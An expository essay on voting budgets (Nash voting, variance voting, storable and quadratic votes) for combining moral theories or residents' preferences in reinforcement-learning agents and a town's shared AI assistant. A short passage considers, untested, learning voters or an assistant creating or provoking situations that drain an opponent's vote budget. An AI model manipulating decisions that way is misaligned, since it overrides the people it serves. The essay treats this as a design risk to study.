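They call their method Nash voting, after the Nash equilibrium, the same kind of equilibrium as in the theory of storable votes. Each theory has its own voter, a small neural network. All voters start with the same budget, which must last for a whole episode, or run of the simulation. At each time step, the vote works as follows:

1. Each voter gives every available action a number, positive to support it or negative to oppose it. If these votes cost more than the voter has left, the program shrinks them to fit.
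2. The program multiplies each voter's numbers by its theory's credence and adds them up. The agent takes the action with the highest total.
3. The program subtracts the cost of the votes from each voter's budget, whether or not that voter got its way.

During training, each voter earns reward only according to its own theory, and it learns by trial and error when to spend.

Lehman and Ecoffet, in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, a slide presentation of the work, give an example of one such vote:

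| | Theory 1 (credence 20%) | Theory 2 (credence 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Budget before the vote | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Vote on doing nothing | 1 | −0.5 |
| Vote on switching | −2 | 1 |
| Cost | 3 | 1.5 |
| Budget after the vote | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The credence-weighted votes total 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 for doing nothing and −0.4 + 0.8 = 0.4 for switching, so the agent switches. Theory 1's voter loses despite spending twice as much as its opponent.

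The cost here is the sum of the votes' absolute values, so each vote uses the same amount of the budget. Ecoffet and Lehman compare this version to cumulative voting. It is also close to storable votes, because unused votes carry over to later decisions. If the cost is instead the sum of their squares, the method becomes a form of quadratic voting.

The credences could instead determine each voter's budget. But under a squared cost, the result would depend on how finely the designer divides the theories. Suppose there is one decision, and deontology has a credence of 40 per cent and utilitarianism 60 per cent. Budgets of 0.4 and 0.6 buy about 0.63 and 0.77 votes, so utilitarianism wins. If the designer splits deontology into two variants with 20 per cent each, the variants together buy about 0.89 votes and deontology wins, although nobody's moral views have changed. This is another form of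 the problem of false identities. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid it by giving every voter the same budget and applying the credences to the votes.

### One decision and two decisions

In training, X varied between 1 and 10. When each episode had a single trolley problem, the theory with the higher credence always won, however many people were on the track, because leftover votes were worthless and neither voter gained by saving them. On the scale in the table, a simple weighted sum would make the agent switch at X = 10 if utilitarianism had a credence above 10 per cent. Under Nash voting, the agent switched only if that credence was above 50 per cent.

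Ecoffet and Lehman then put two trolley problems in each episode without renewing the budgets. The number of people in the second problem was random, so the voters did not know it when they voted on the first. The first decision now depended partly on the stakes. When few people were on the track, the agent tended to save votes for the second problem, where the stakes would probably be higher. Nobody had programmed this behaviour, which resembles how Casella's students saved their bonus votes.

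The test is limited because only utilitarianism's stakes varied. Switching always counted as a loss of 1 for deontology, so the experiment does not show how two voters behave when both have strong and weak preferences. Two decisions are also too few to help a small minority. If we treat each trolley problem as one vote, a voter with a credence below one third cannot win either vote against an opponent that divides its budget evenly.

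### Failure to compromise

A different problem appears when there are more than two options. In another version of the trolley problem, the switch now diverts the trolley towards two people, and the agent can also stop it by pushing a large man onto the track.

| | Push the man | Switch (harms two people) | Do nothing (harms X people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

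If X is 10, switching is an attractive compromise because it is nearly the best outcome for utilitarianism and, for deontology, much better than pushing. Yet apart from minor errors, Nash voting never chose it. Instead, it chose the option ranked first by the theory with the higher credence, even if that theory's lead was tiny.

Ecoffet and Lehman attribute this partly to how much the voters knew about each other. A voter that always faces the same opponent can learn how that opponent votes and counter its votes exactly. They therefore trained the voters against randomly chosen opponents. In each episode, each voter represented utilitarianism, deontology or an artificial theory that objected more to switching than to pushing, without knowing which theory its opponent represented. When they later tested utilitarianism against deontology, the agent sometimes chose the compromise.

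### Unstable learning

These results are rough. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each version only once and plotted its decisions at 20 points during training. When the decisions kept changing, they published the plot they judged closest to an equilibrium. In an experiment that repeated the three-option problem on a single budget, the voters' behaviour never settled, and it was unclear whether any stable equilibrium existed.

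A squared cost made learning less stable. It gave the same results as the absolute-value cost in three experiments, including those with one and two ordinary trolley problems. In three others, the results differed and were highly unstable. The agent sometimes chose the compromise even when the voters knew their opponents, but Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that this was a training error. In a related experiment, where the agent had to lie to a guard before it could push the man, it sometimes lied and then didn't push him. Another option is better under each theory, since the lie is wrong under deontology and saves nobody by itself.

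We can infer little from this about quadratic voting in a large electorate. The general argument for a squared cost assumes that each vote has a small and roughly equal chance of deciding the result, but with two voters, an extra vote often either decides the result or changes nothing. The design of the networks may also have contributed. In training, their votes were drawn at random from a bell-shaped distribution centered on one value, which poorly suits strategies that weaker voters sometimes need, such as staking everything on a randomly chosen decision. For the published plots, Ecoffet and Lehman removed the randomness.

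### Exhausting an opponent's budget

Ecoffet and Lehman also worry, though they did not test this, that a voter might learn to create situations in which its opponent has a lot to lose, forcing the opponent to spend its budget. Suppose one voter in a household robot is rewarded for speed and another for avoiding damage. The first could steer the robot through a room full of glassware. The second would then spend most of its votes on preventing breakages and have few left for the decisions that matter most to the first.

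This would be a strong form of agenda control. The chairs in Casella's experiment could only reorder a fixed list of three proposals, but an agent's actions can create new decisions. The voters could not do this in the trolley experiments with two problems, because the second problem did not depend on what the agent did in the first. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that methods for encouraging cooperation between learning agents might help.

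### Variance voting

Strategic voting causes both the insensitivity to stakes and the failure to compromise, so Ecoffet and Lehman's alternative removes it. In variance voting, the program calculates each theory's votes from its preferences. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total future reward that theory i can expect if the agent takes action a in situation s and later follows the results of the votes. Let μᵢ(s) be the average of Qᵢ over the k available actions. The vote is

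Vᵢ(s, a) = (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / √(σᵢ² + ε)

where σᵢ² is the average of

(1/k) × Σₐ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s))²

over all the situations the agent encounters, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The agent takes the action with the highest credence-weighted total, Σᵢ Cᵢ × Vᵢ(s, a), where Cᵢ is the credence of theory i.

Subtracting the average removes a theory's general tendency to give high or low scores. Dividing by the square root of σᵢ² gives all theories' votes the same typical size, so multiplying a theory's rewards by ten doesn't change its votes. A theory can still cast large votes in some situations if it casts small ones in others.

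Ecoffet and Lehman derive the formula from Nash voting with a squared cost, assuming votes must be proportional to preferences and the sequence of situations is fixed. Each voter then does best to subtract the average, which saves votes without affecting the result, and to scale its votes to use exactly the full budget. A person who spreads a fixed budget of credits over many decisions, and believes every vote is equally likely to be pivotal, would make the same calculation.

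Variance voting accounts for the stakes even when there is only one decision per episode, because its scaling uses the average over many episodes. It also chooses the compromise in the three-option problem when the credences are fairly close. It never chooses an action when every theory prefers the same alternative, whereas Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting may sometimes do so.

Its main weakness is that an option nobody wants can change the result. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" button to the original trolley problem, with a value of −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology. The agent never pressed it, but it became much less likely to switch. The button greatly increases the spread of utilitarianism's values, so the formula shrinks utilitarianism's votes on everything else. The table gives a rough calculation of the utilitarian credence needed for the agent to switch,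 treating the whole problem as a single choice.

| People on the track (X) | Nash voting | Variance voting | Variance voting with the doomsday button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 84% | 97% |
| 5 | 50% | 57% | 89% |
| 10 | 50% | 37% | 78% |

The designer could delete options that every theory rejects, but this would stop working if she gave even slight credence to a theory that favoured doomsday. Nash voting avoids the problem because its voters do not need to use any of their budget to oppose an option that no theory supports.

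Variance voting can also make the agent switch back and forth without settling on a policy. Ecoffet and Lehman construct a case in which the agent first chooses between two paths, and each theory has more at stake later on the path it prefers. If the agent takes theory 2's path, theory 2's values vary more, so its votes shrink and theory 1 wins the first choice. Once the agent takes theory 1's path, theory 1's votes shrink and theory 2 wins. Choosing between the paths at random would solve this, but they did not test an algorithm that could learn to do so. In their experiments, variance voting was much more stable than Nash voting.

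### From moral theories to people

Ecoffet and Lehman describe a credence as the fraction of an imagined electorate that supports a theory, so credences of 55 and 45 per cent could stand for the population shares of groups A and B in the earlier example. The incentive to save votes when a budget covers several decisions also applies to people.

But one network casts all the votes for a theory, so it avoids the coordination problem that real minorities face. The networks also trained for ten million time steps. They started every episode with a full budget, as the students in the laboratory did in every round.

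Variance voting carries over less well to people, because the program must know every voter's preferences. The program can calculate them for a moral theory that has a reward function, but it would have to ask people for theirs. If it rescaled their answers in the same way, a person could gain by exaggerating their preferences on close decisions and claiming indifference on settled ones.

Moral theories also have no welfare of their own, so deontology is not treated unfairly if it loses every vote. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) makes a related objection to other work that treats a single agent's goals as competing agents. It argues that "objectives are not agents" and that voting rules exist to balance the interests of separate agents. This objection is much weaker when each voter represents a person.

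Some adjustments that make sense for theories would be hard to justify for people. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) argue that credences should change with the situation. In their example, a firefighting robot must save either a patient or a supply of scarce insulin. It has too little time to predict the consequences reliably, so they would give utilitarianism less weight, even if most people favour it. They show that such adjustments can make an action lose even though every theory prefers it. If the voters were people, the same adjustment would also take voting power from those who held a particular view.

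### Later work

No published experiment appears to have trained agents to spend a fixed stock of votes on people's behalf over a long series of decisions. The closest work either calculates the strategies instead of learning them or replaces the fixed budget with something else.

*Auction-Based Scheduling* (Avni, Mallik and Sadhukhan, 2023) gives each of two goals its own policy and budget, with the budgets adding up to 1. At each step the policies bid to choose the next move, and the higher bidder pays its bid to the other. In one example, the first policy needs a budget of just over 1/4. It bids 1/4 on the first move, and if it wins, it is sure to reach its goal. If it loses, it receives at least 1/4 from the other policy, which leaves it with more than half of the total, enough to win the second move. The second policy needs just over 1/2, which it saves for the second move. These budgets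 can add up to less than 1, so both policies can be given enough to guarantee their goals, whatever the other does. But the guarantees apply only when a single path can satisfy both goals, which is not the case for a minority that disagrees with the majority on every decision.

Shabadi and Mallik (2026), in *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*, train the bidders by reinforcement learning. In their main test, a robot delivers food to moving cats before they wander off, and a separate bidder represents each cat. Bids reduce a bidder's reward instead of using up a budget. When every bidder's bid reduced its reward, the robot scored 72.5 on average (cats fed minus cats missed), compared with 49.4 when only the winner's did. The best version with a single policy for all the cats scored 51.8. When bids didn't reduce rewards at all, the bidders all bid too much and performance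 fell.

Deducting bids from reward brings back the problem of scale, because a bidder whose rewards are ten times larger can bid ten times as much. This did little harm when the cats all counted equally, but it would matter if the bidders were people or moral theories. Shabadi and Mallik also point out that one very urgent request can beat a larger number of less urgent ones, even when serving the larger group would do more good. They suggest adding something like majority voting to correct this.

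*Karma Mechanisms for Decentralised, Cooperative Multi Agent Path Finding* (2026) uses credits that carry over between conflicts. When two robots' paths cross, the one that changes its route receives credit from the other and is then less likely to give way next time. This is close to the original idea of storable votes, except that robots earn credits by yielding instead of starting with a fixed stock for a whole series of decisions.

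Several recent systems use voting budgets for one question at a time. In *MALLM* (2025), language models each divide 10 points among proposed answers. In *Mixture-of-Models* (2026), they each divide up to 100 points, and the program takes square roots to limit the effect of putting everything on one answer. Neither system lets a model save points for a question it can judge better. *Fair Compromises in Participatory Budgeting* (2025) trains simulated voters to fill in ballots on public projects, but they also have no stock of votes to spread over time.

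*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) considers people with different reward functions who share one agent. It applies rules such as approval voting to the agent's whole policy instead of holding a vote at each step, so nobody has a voting budget to manage.

The scaling step in variance voting resembles one used to train language models. *GDPO* (2026) adjusts each of several rewards to a common scale before adding them, so that the sum preserves more of the differences between answers. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that this still weights the rewards implicitly, and that conflicting preferences can still interfere with each other during training. Variance voting also weights rewards implicitly. Ecoffet and Lehman acknowledge that, once the scales have settled, it is equivalent to training the agent on a single weighted sum of all the theories' rewards.

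## Applying voting budgets to the decisions of a shared AI

A neural network can vote at every step of a simulation, but people have little time to vote. An assistant that serves a town might make thousands of choices a day about what to say, whose request to handle first and when to refuse. The town could vote on almost none of these, so it would have to vote on things that come up less often, such as standing rules for the assistant's behaviour, individual decisions with unusually high stakes, or the weights in a formula the assistant uses repeatedly.

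Suppose the town has 1,000 users, 800 in a majority and 200 in a minority that always disagrees with it.

### Standing rules

A standing rule covers a whole class of cases. It might set whether the assistant answers in the minority's language, how long it keeps conversations or when it reports a suspected crime. Suppose the town votes on 24 rules each January, and everyone receives 24 storable votes for the year. Because all the rules are on one ballot, people can compare them before using any votes.

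If every majority member casts one vote on each rule, the majority has 800 votes on each. The minority could agree that each member will put five votes on each of four rules and the last four on a fifth. They would win four rules by 1,000 votes to 800, tie on the fifth and lose the other nineteen. If a coin toss settles the tie, they win 4.5 rules a year on average, or 19 per cent, compared with none under majority rule.

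Quadratic voting would help the minority less. With 100 credits each, majority members can cast two votes on every rule, totaling 1,600 votes per rule. Minority members who spend all their credits on one rule cast ten votes each and win it by 2,000 to 1,600. If they split their credits equally between two rules, they can cast only seven votes each per rule and lose both by 1,600 to 1,400.

The minority's plan also depends on secrecy, because the majority has 19,200 storable votes and could defend any five rules if it knew which ones. Even if the majority plays its best strategy, a coordinated minority of this size could expect to win about an eighth of the decisions, or three rules a year.

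Comparing 24 rules is hard, and people in Cheng's survey experiment seemed to give up comparing everything on a list that long. For anyone who doesn't want to plan, the software could ask only which side they are on and cast one vote per rule. This default would save effort but would also keep the majority at full strength on every rule. If only half the majority took part, the minority could win a rule with three votes per member instead of five.

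Rules should probably not last for many years. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update*, which summarises several projects that collected public views on AI behaviour, reports that many teams found these views changed often. But if every rule is put to a vote again each January, the minority must spend votes every year to keep what it has already won.

### Individual decisions with high stakes

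Some single decisions affect many people. In a water shortage, for example, the assistant might have to choose which district loses pressure first. Nobody can list such decisions at the start of the year, so giving people votes regularly makes more sense than holding a yearly ballot.

Suppose one such decision comes up each month and everyone receives one storable vote a month, as in Casella's original rule. If majority members cast each vote in the month they receive it, minority members must save for five months to win by 1,000 votes to 800. They can win in May and October, and they end the year with two votes each. If the decision they care about most comes in March, they have only three votes each and lose 800 to 600.

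People would also have to respond at short notice, perhaps at night. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) considers software delegates that stand in for absent voters over a long series of decisions. A delegate with a voting budget would have a harder task than one that only reports which options a person approves of, because it would need to judge how much that person cares about today's decision compared with future ones.

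Someone must also decide which cases go to a vote. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, suggest three warning signs: the system's objectives conflict, the people affected disagree about values, or the system lacks information it needs to act responsibly. They wrote 91 test prompts with such problems and gave them to four language models. The models recognised the problem and handled it suitably in only 13.7 per cent of the 364 responses. The test was a small pilot with artificial prompts, but it suggests that an assistant left to flag its own contested decisions could miss many of them. Flagging too many would also be a problem, because people would lose patience or run out of votes.

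### Weights in a formula

An assistant that ranks repair requests might score each one on its urgency, cost and waiting time. The town could vote once a year on how much weight to give each factor. One ballot would then govern thousands of decisions, and nobody would have to save votes from month to month. But the results would be hard to foresee. A person may want waiting time to count for more without knowing how often this would change the order of the requests.

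When people vote on each weight separately, a group can also win a vote without changing the ranking. Suppose the formula gives equal weight to urgency, cost, waiting time and disabled access, and the minority spends most of its budget to double the weight on access. If the majority doubles the other three weights, every score doubles and the ranking stays the same. It would be better to ask each person for a complete formula and then combine the formulas.

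### Which decisions suit a budget

A voting budget works best when people can judge many decisions separately. They can do this fairly well with a rule about language and a rule about storing conversations. They can't with a rule that lets the assistant give medical advice and a rule that makes it refer patients to a doctor, because many people would want at least one of the two and can't express that on separate ballots.

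The groups must also have different priorities. If both care most about the same rules, the minority can win them only by surprise, and its victories may lower total welfare. The town could check this in advance by asking a sample of residents to divide 100 points among last year's rules. If the minority and the majority gave most of their points to the same few rules, a budget would do little good.

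Stakes should be roughly comparable too. Suppose one of the 24 rules matters far more than the rest, and every majority member puts all 24 votes on it. The minority cannot win that rule, but it can win the other 23 with one vote per member on each. Counting victories would then greatly overstate how well the minority did. The town could hold separate ballots, with separate budgets, for major and minor rules, but someone would have to sort the rules, and people could no longer give up influence on minor rules to gain it on major ones.

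Standing rules come closest to meeting these conditions. Emergency decisions vary too much in importance, and the weights in a formula depend on each other.

### Who writes the questions

The company or public agency that operates the assistant would probably draft the ballot, and it could weaken the minority without changing anyone's votes. Suppose the minority plans to spend five votes per member to have the assistant answer in its language. The operator splits this rule into five, for schools, housing, health, transport and taxes, so the ballot now has 28 rules. If the majority spreads its 19,200 votes evenly, it has about 686 on each. The minority needs four votes per member to win each of the five new rules, so each member must spend 20 of their 24 votes instead of five. Giving everyone an extra vote for each extra rule would not solve the problem, because the majority would again have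 800 votes on each rule and each minority member would need to spend 25 of their 28.

The operator could also bundle the language rule with something the minority fears, such as sharing its conversations with the police. Casella's experiment on agenda control is only mildly reassuring, because the chair could change the order of the proposals but could not split or combine them. An assistant could even provoke disputes that force one side to spend its votes. Ecoffet and Lehman had a similar concern, that learning agents might exhaust each other's budgets.

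An independent panel could set the list of questions before anyone receives votes and limit each question to a single subject. It could also let a small number of users, say 50, demand a vote on a matter the operator has left out. This would take time, and people would argue about what counts as one subject. The panel would also hold much of the power the operator had before, so both groups would need to accept its members.

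### A single overriding concern

A minority with only one concern can easily decide where to put its votes, but the majority can easily guess that choice. If 200 people put all their storable votes on one rule, they cast 4,800. The majority can beat them with 4,801, a quarter of its votes. Under quadratic voting, the majority needs an even smaller share of its budget. The minority can cast at most 2,000 votes on one rule, while the 800 majority members can cast 2,400 by using nine of their 100 credits each to buy three votes. The minority therefore wins only if the majority does not care enough to spend even this much.

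Sometimes the town can avoid the conflict by letting people choose their own settings. For example, an assistant can speak to each person in the language they choose, so the town may not need a common rule about language. But personal settings mean more versions of the assistant to test, and they don't work when one person's choice affects others, as with the order of repairs. A legal right would protect the minority in such cases, but it would be hard to change if the minority's claim turned out to be weak or circumstances changed.

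### Many options and unacceptable harms

The voting budgets discussed so far are mostly meant for yes-or-no questions, but a language model can write almost any number of answers to a question. People who support one position may then split their votes among several versions of it.

Similar versions of an option can also cause problems in ordinary training. Developers commonly train language models by asking people to compare pairs of answers and rewarding the model for the kind they prefer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that under idealised conditions this works like a Borda count, which scores an option by how often people prefer it to the alternatives. This method favours answers that many people find fairly good over answers that fewer people strongly support. Adding near copies of an answer can also change the scores of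 the others, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

One remedy is to shorten the list with vetoes before anyone spends votes. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) imagine giving each voter an equal budget for blocking options. In the basic version, a fifth of the voters can rule out up to about a fifth of the options if they agree on which are the worst. Voters may not help block options they find acceptable. In a stronger version, a group's power to block an option depends on how many people approve of that option, and at least half the voters approve of every option that survives. If the other 800 people in the town approve of an option, the minority's blocking power rises from 20 to 25 per cent.

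Dong and colleagues tried their methods on 319 cases in which people had ranked four AI answers to an ethical question. In 50 of these cases, a majority-approval rule accepted at least one answer that a minority could have blocked under the basic version. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) proposes similar protection for the Habermas machine, a system that uses language models to write statements a divided group might accept. The paper criticizes the system's current voting rule because it can override a minority to satisfy even a slight majority.

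After the vetoes, people could use their voting budgets to choose between the two most popular options left. This takes extra work, since voters must first judge a long list. Vetoes also do little when the list is short. With only two options, a minority of 20 per cent cannot block either, because each makes up half the list. Dong and colleagues also assume that people answer truthfully, although someone could call a tolerable option unacceptable to help her favourite.

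Some options should not be on the ballot at all, because a voting budget meant to protect one minority can also let it harm a smaller one. For example, if the minority of 200 wanted the assistant to publish the medical records of ten residents, and most other people didn't notice the proposal, the ten could not stop it because they have only 240 storable votes between them.

Bao and colleagues recommend applying limits on safety, privacy and legality before the system weighs anything else. The town could use vetoes to help draw up such limits, but a group as small as ten would have almost no blocking power, so courts or an independent body would still have to protect it. A long list of limits would also leave less for people to decide and give more power to whoever interprets them.

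### Votes that last all year

A single ballot in January gives people few opportunities to hoard votes. If the town votes on two rules a month, people may keep saving votes in case a worse rule comes up, and reach December with more than they need. They will then cast the leftover votes even on rules they barely care about.

The town could issue two votes a month and let each expire after a year, so that there would be no single day by which everyone had to use all their remaining votes. Some people would still waste votes that were about to expire, but not all at once. A cap on saved votes would prevent a group from surprising others by spending a large number at once, but it would hurt small minorities most, because they need the most votes per member to win anything.

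Visible balances create another weakness. If everyone can see in September that minority members have only two votes left, majority members can save their own votes, and the operator can hold back a proposal the minority would oppose until that point. The town could hide the balances and publish only the winning options until the end of the year. People would have to wait months to check the totals, and an operator who ran the software might still see the balances. An outside auditor could run the count instead, at some expense.

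New residents need votes too, but a full year's supply would give them too much power over the remaining rules. A hundred people who joined in December with 24 votes each could cast 1,200 votes on each of the last two rules and defeat the majority's 800. The town could instead give each newcomer two votes, one for each remaining rule. Newcomers would then have as many votes as people who have voted steadily all year but fewer than people who have saved, so they could not express a strong preference soon after arriving. The town would also need identity checks to stop people from leaving and rejoining to refill their budgets.

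### Trials with AI behaviour

The best-known trials of quadratic voting on AI behaviour used Inclusive.AI, an online platform developed by Tanusree Sharma and her co-authors. OpenAI gave the project $110,000 for one year, according to *OpenAI-funded project aims to represent underserved groups in AI development* (2023), a notice from the University of Illinois. Participants discussed a question with a chatbot and then with other people before voting with tokens.

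Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making*, asked 102 people from countries such as Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and Nigeria, and 75 blind people in the United States, how an image generator should handle the request "A nurse helping a CEO". The generator might show a female nurse and a male chief executive. The options were to leave the model unchanged, use more information about the user, track and apply the user's preferences, or add specific tags to requests.

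The researchers randomly assigned each person to quadratic voting or to a weighted method that they call ranked voting. They also varied whether everyone had the same number of tokens or a fifth of the people held 80 per cent of them. In the first group, people using quadratic voting gave a smaller share of their tokens to the option of using more information about the user, by about 11 percentage points, than people using ranked voting did. The voting method had a statistically significant effect on how this group divided its tokens, but not once the analysis allowed for a joint effect of the method and the number of tokens. Among the blind participants, the method made no clear difference.

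Participants enjoyed the process, rating it 6.2 out of 7 on average. Those who used quadratic voting thought it fairer but rated it lower on participation and civil liberties. With so many questions and only 18 to 27 people in each version of the experiment, some of these differences could easily be due to chance.

Sharma, Kwon and colleagues' interim report on the same experiment, in *Inclusive.AI*, states that different voting arrangements produced different winners. Different people used each arrangement, which may partly explain this. But the average shares of tokens were fairly similar across arrangements. In the first group, tracking preferences received the largest share under all four arrangements, and among blind participants, adding tags did so under three.

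Sharma and colleagues write that quadratic voting gave marginalised people much more influence than one vote per person would have. Their experiment cannot show this, because nobody in it used one vote per person. The researchers also recruited only from groups they considered underserved, so there was no outside majority to vote against the participants.

*Aligning AI with Public Values* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study with the same platform, asked 114 Americans how a language model should interpret a video of a presidential debate. The option of providing more specific facts received the largest share of tokens under all four arrangements, from 33 to 43 per cent. Quadratic voting with equal tokens increased trust in the outcome, according to the study's statistical analysis, but its average satisfaction score, 3.9 out of 5, was slightly lower than those of the other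 arrangements.

Neither trial tested whether people can manage a voting budget over several decisions. Participants divided tokens among four answers to one question and could not save any for another. Some also doubted that the vote would have any effect. "I am skeptical that developers will do the right thing," one wrote in the larger trial. A minority has little reason to give up influence on one rule for more influence on another if the operator can ignore both results.

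### Giving more weight to people who have lost

With a voting budget, people decide for themselves when to give way. Perpetual voting, which Lackner introduced in 2020, makes this adjustment automatically. Voters mark the options they approve of, and the rule takes account of earlier results. In one of Lackner's examples, which *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) describes, a person's vote has a weight of

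1 / (1 + s)

where s is the number of times she has already got an option she approved of.

In the earlier example, groups A and B have 55 and 45 members and disagree on everything. A wins the first decision by 55 to 45. Its members' weights then fall to 1/2, so B wins the second by 45 to 27.5. Everyone now has a weight of 1/2, and A wins the third. Over 20 decisions, A wins eleven and B wins nine, exactly in proportion to their sizes. B's members don't have to plan, coordinate or hide anything. Researchers also study how long a "dry spell" of repeated losses can last under such rules, which is a useful measure for a minority. However, *Perpetual Voting* (2021) finds that few of these rules give groups a proportional share even in simple cases.

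Perpetual voting ignores how strongly people care about each issue. In the three-issue example, B always wins the second issue, so it wins the one it cares about most only if the operator puts that one second. The operator could also help A by adding decisions that nobody disputes. If A has won once and the town then makes ten decisions that everyone approves of, the weights fall to 1/12 for A's members and 1/11 for B's, and A wins the next dispute by about 4.6 to 4.1. Lackner considered this problem and proposed that uncontroversial decisions should not affect the others. Under a voting budget, people can avoid this problem by spending nothing when everyone agrees.

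### Proportional formulas

Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, look for a fair way to combine people's formulas when an AI system must use a single formula to rank things repeatedly. Each person's formula is a set of weights, and the usual method averages them. If 55 people hold exactly the opposite weights to the other 45, the average always produces the ranking the 55 want, and the 45 disagree with the order of every pair of items.

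Baharav and colleagues propose the angular mean, the direction that minimises the average squared angle to everyone's arrow. Here it lies 81 degrees from A's arrow and 99 degrees from B's. If the items are spread evenly in all directions, two formulas at an angle of d degrees agree on the order of a share of pairs equal to

1 − d/180

A therefore agrees with 55 per cent of the results and B with 45 per cent. Baharav and colleagues prove that, under the same assumption, every group agrees with a share of the results at least as large as its share of the population.

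This protection is weaker than it may seem, because a random ranking would agree with each person on half of all pairs on average, which is more than any minority's proportional share. In the example, an arrow 81 degrees from A's arrow points mostly in a direction that neither group cares about. If the groups disagree about whether urgent repairs should come first, the compromise ranks repairs mainly by something other than urgency.

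Baharav and colleagues also tested the method on data from three surveys. People's formulas were similar enough that the ordinary average worked well. To create more disagreement, they reduced each dataset to two characteristics. In the data on kidney patients, the worst-served of the 404 people then agreed with only about 0.1 per cent of the results under the ordinary average and 0.8 per cent under the angular mean. The figure was 19 per cent under a more flexible method, which builds each ranking one item at a time and reduces the weight of people who supported the items already chosen. This is rather like automatically deducting votes from their budgets.

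The angular mean uses the relative importance a person gives to different characteristics. But it makes every arrow the same length, so how much she cares about the ranking as a whole has no effect. She also cannot gain more influence over the cases that matter most to her.

### Voting issue by issue

With a voting budget, people can gain by anticipating how others will vote. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that remove this incentive. For each choice the AI faces, these methods consider only which side each person is on, so nobody can gain by exaggerating how strongly they feel.

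Majority rule on each choice is one such method. Another picks a person at random for each choice and follows her preference, so a 45 per cent minority gets its way 45 per cent of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, ordinary training on people's comparisons has the same average effect as picking one of those people at random and following her answer.

The table applies these methods to the three-issue example. The results for perpetual voting and the lottery are averages. Under perpetual voting, the issues come up in random order.

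| Method | What B wins | Gain per A member | Gain per B member | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | Nothing | 6 | 0 | 330 |
| Perpetual voting | The second issue, whatever it is | 4 | 2 | 310 |
| Lottery on each issue | Each issue 45% of the time | 3.3 | 2.7 | 303 |
| Voting budget, if each group follows its priorities | Issue 3 | 5 | 3 | 410 |

Perpetual voting and the lottery share victories more equally than majority rule, but they lower total welfare because B often wins an issue on which it gains less than A loses. The budget gives both groups a better result than perpetual voting does on average. Unlike the other methods, though, the budget depends on the groups having different priorities and on A's members not uniting to defend issue 3.

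Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the lottery can perform extremely badly when a small group cares intensely about something and nearly everyone else mildly prefers the opposite, which is the situation voting budgets are meant for. This situation did not arise in their data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and answers from language models. That is some evidence that the problem may be less common than advocates of budgets suppose, although the kidney and trolley data record people's judgements about strangers rather than about decisions that would affect their own lives.

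They also consider setting a floor under each person's welfare. In data from 2,387 people who had compared answers from language models, some people were worse off under the lottery than if the system had chosen between answers at random. The same was true under ordinary training and under a method that maximised total welfare. A floor prevented this but lowered average welfare, and protecting a small number of people accounted for most of that loss. To apply a floor, the system needs information about how strongly each person feels, so people would again have a reason to exaggerate. An equal voting budget limits exaggeration but cannot guarantee anyone a minimum level of welfare.
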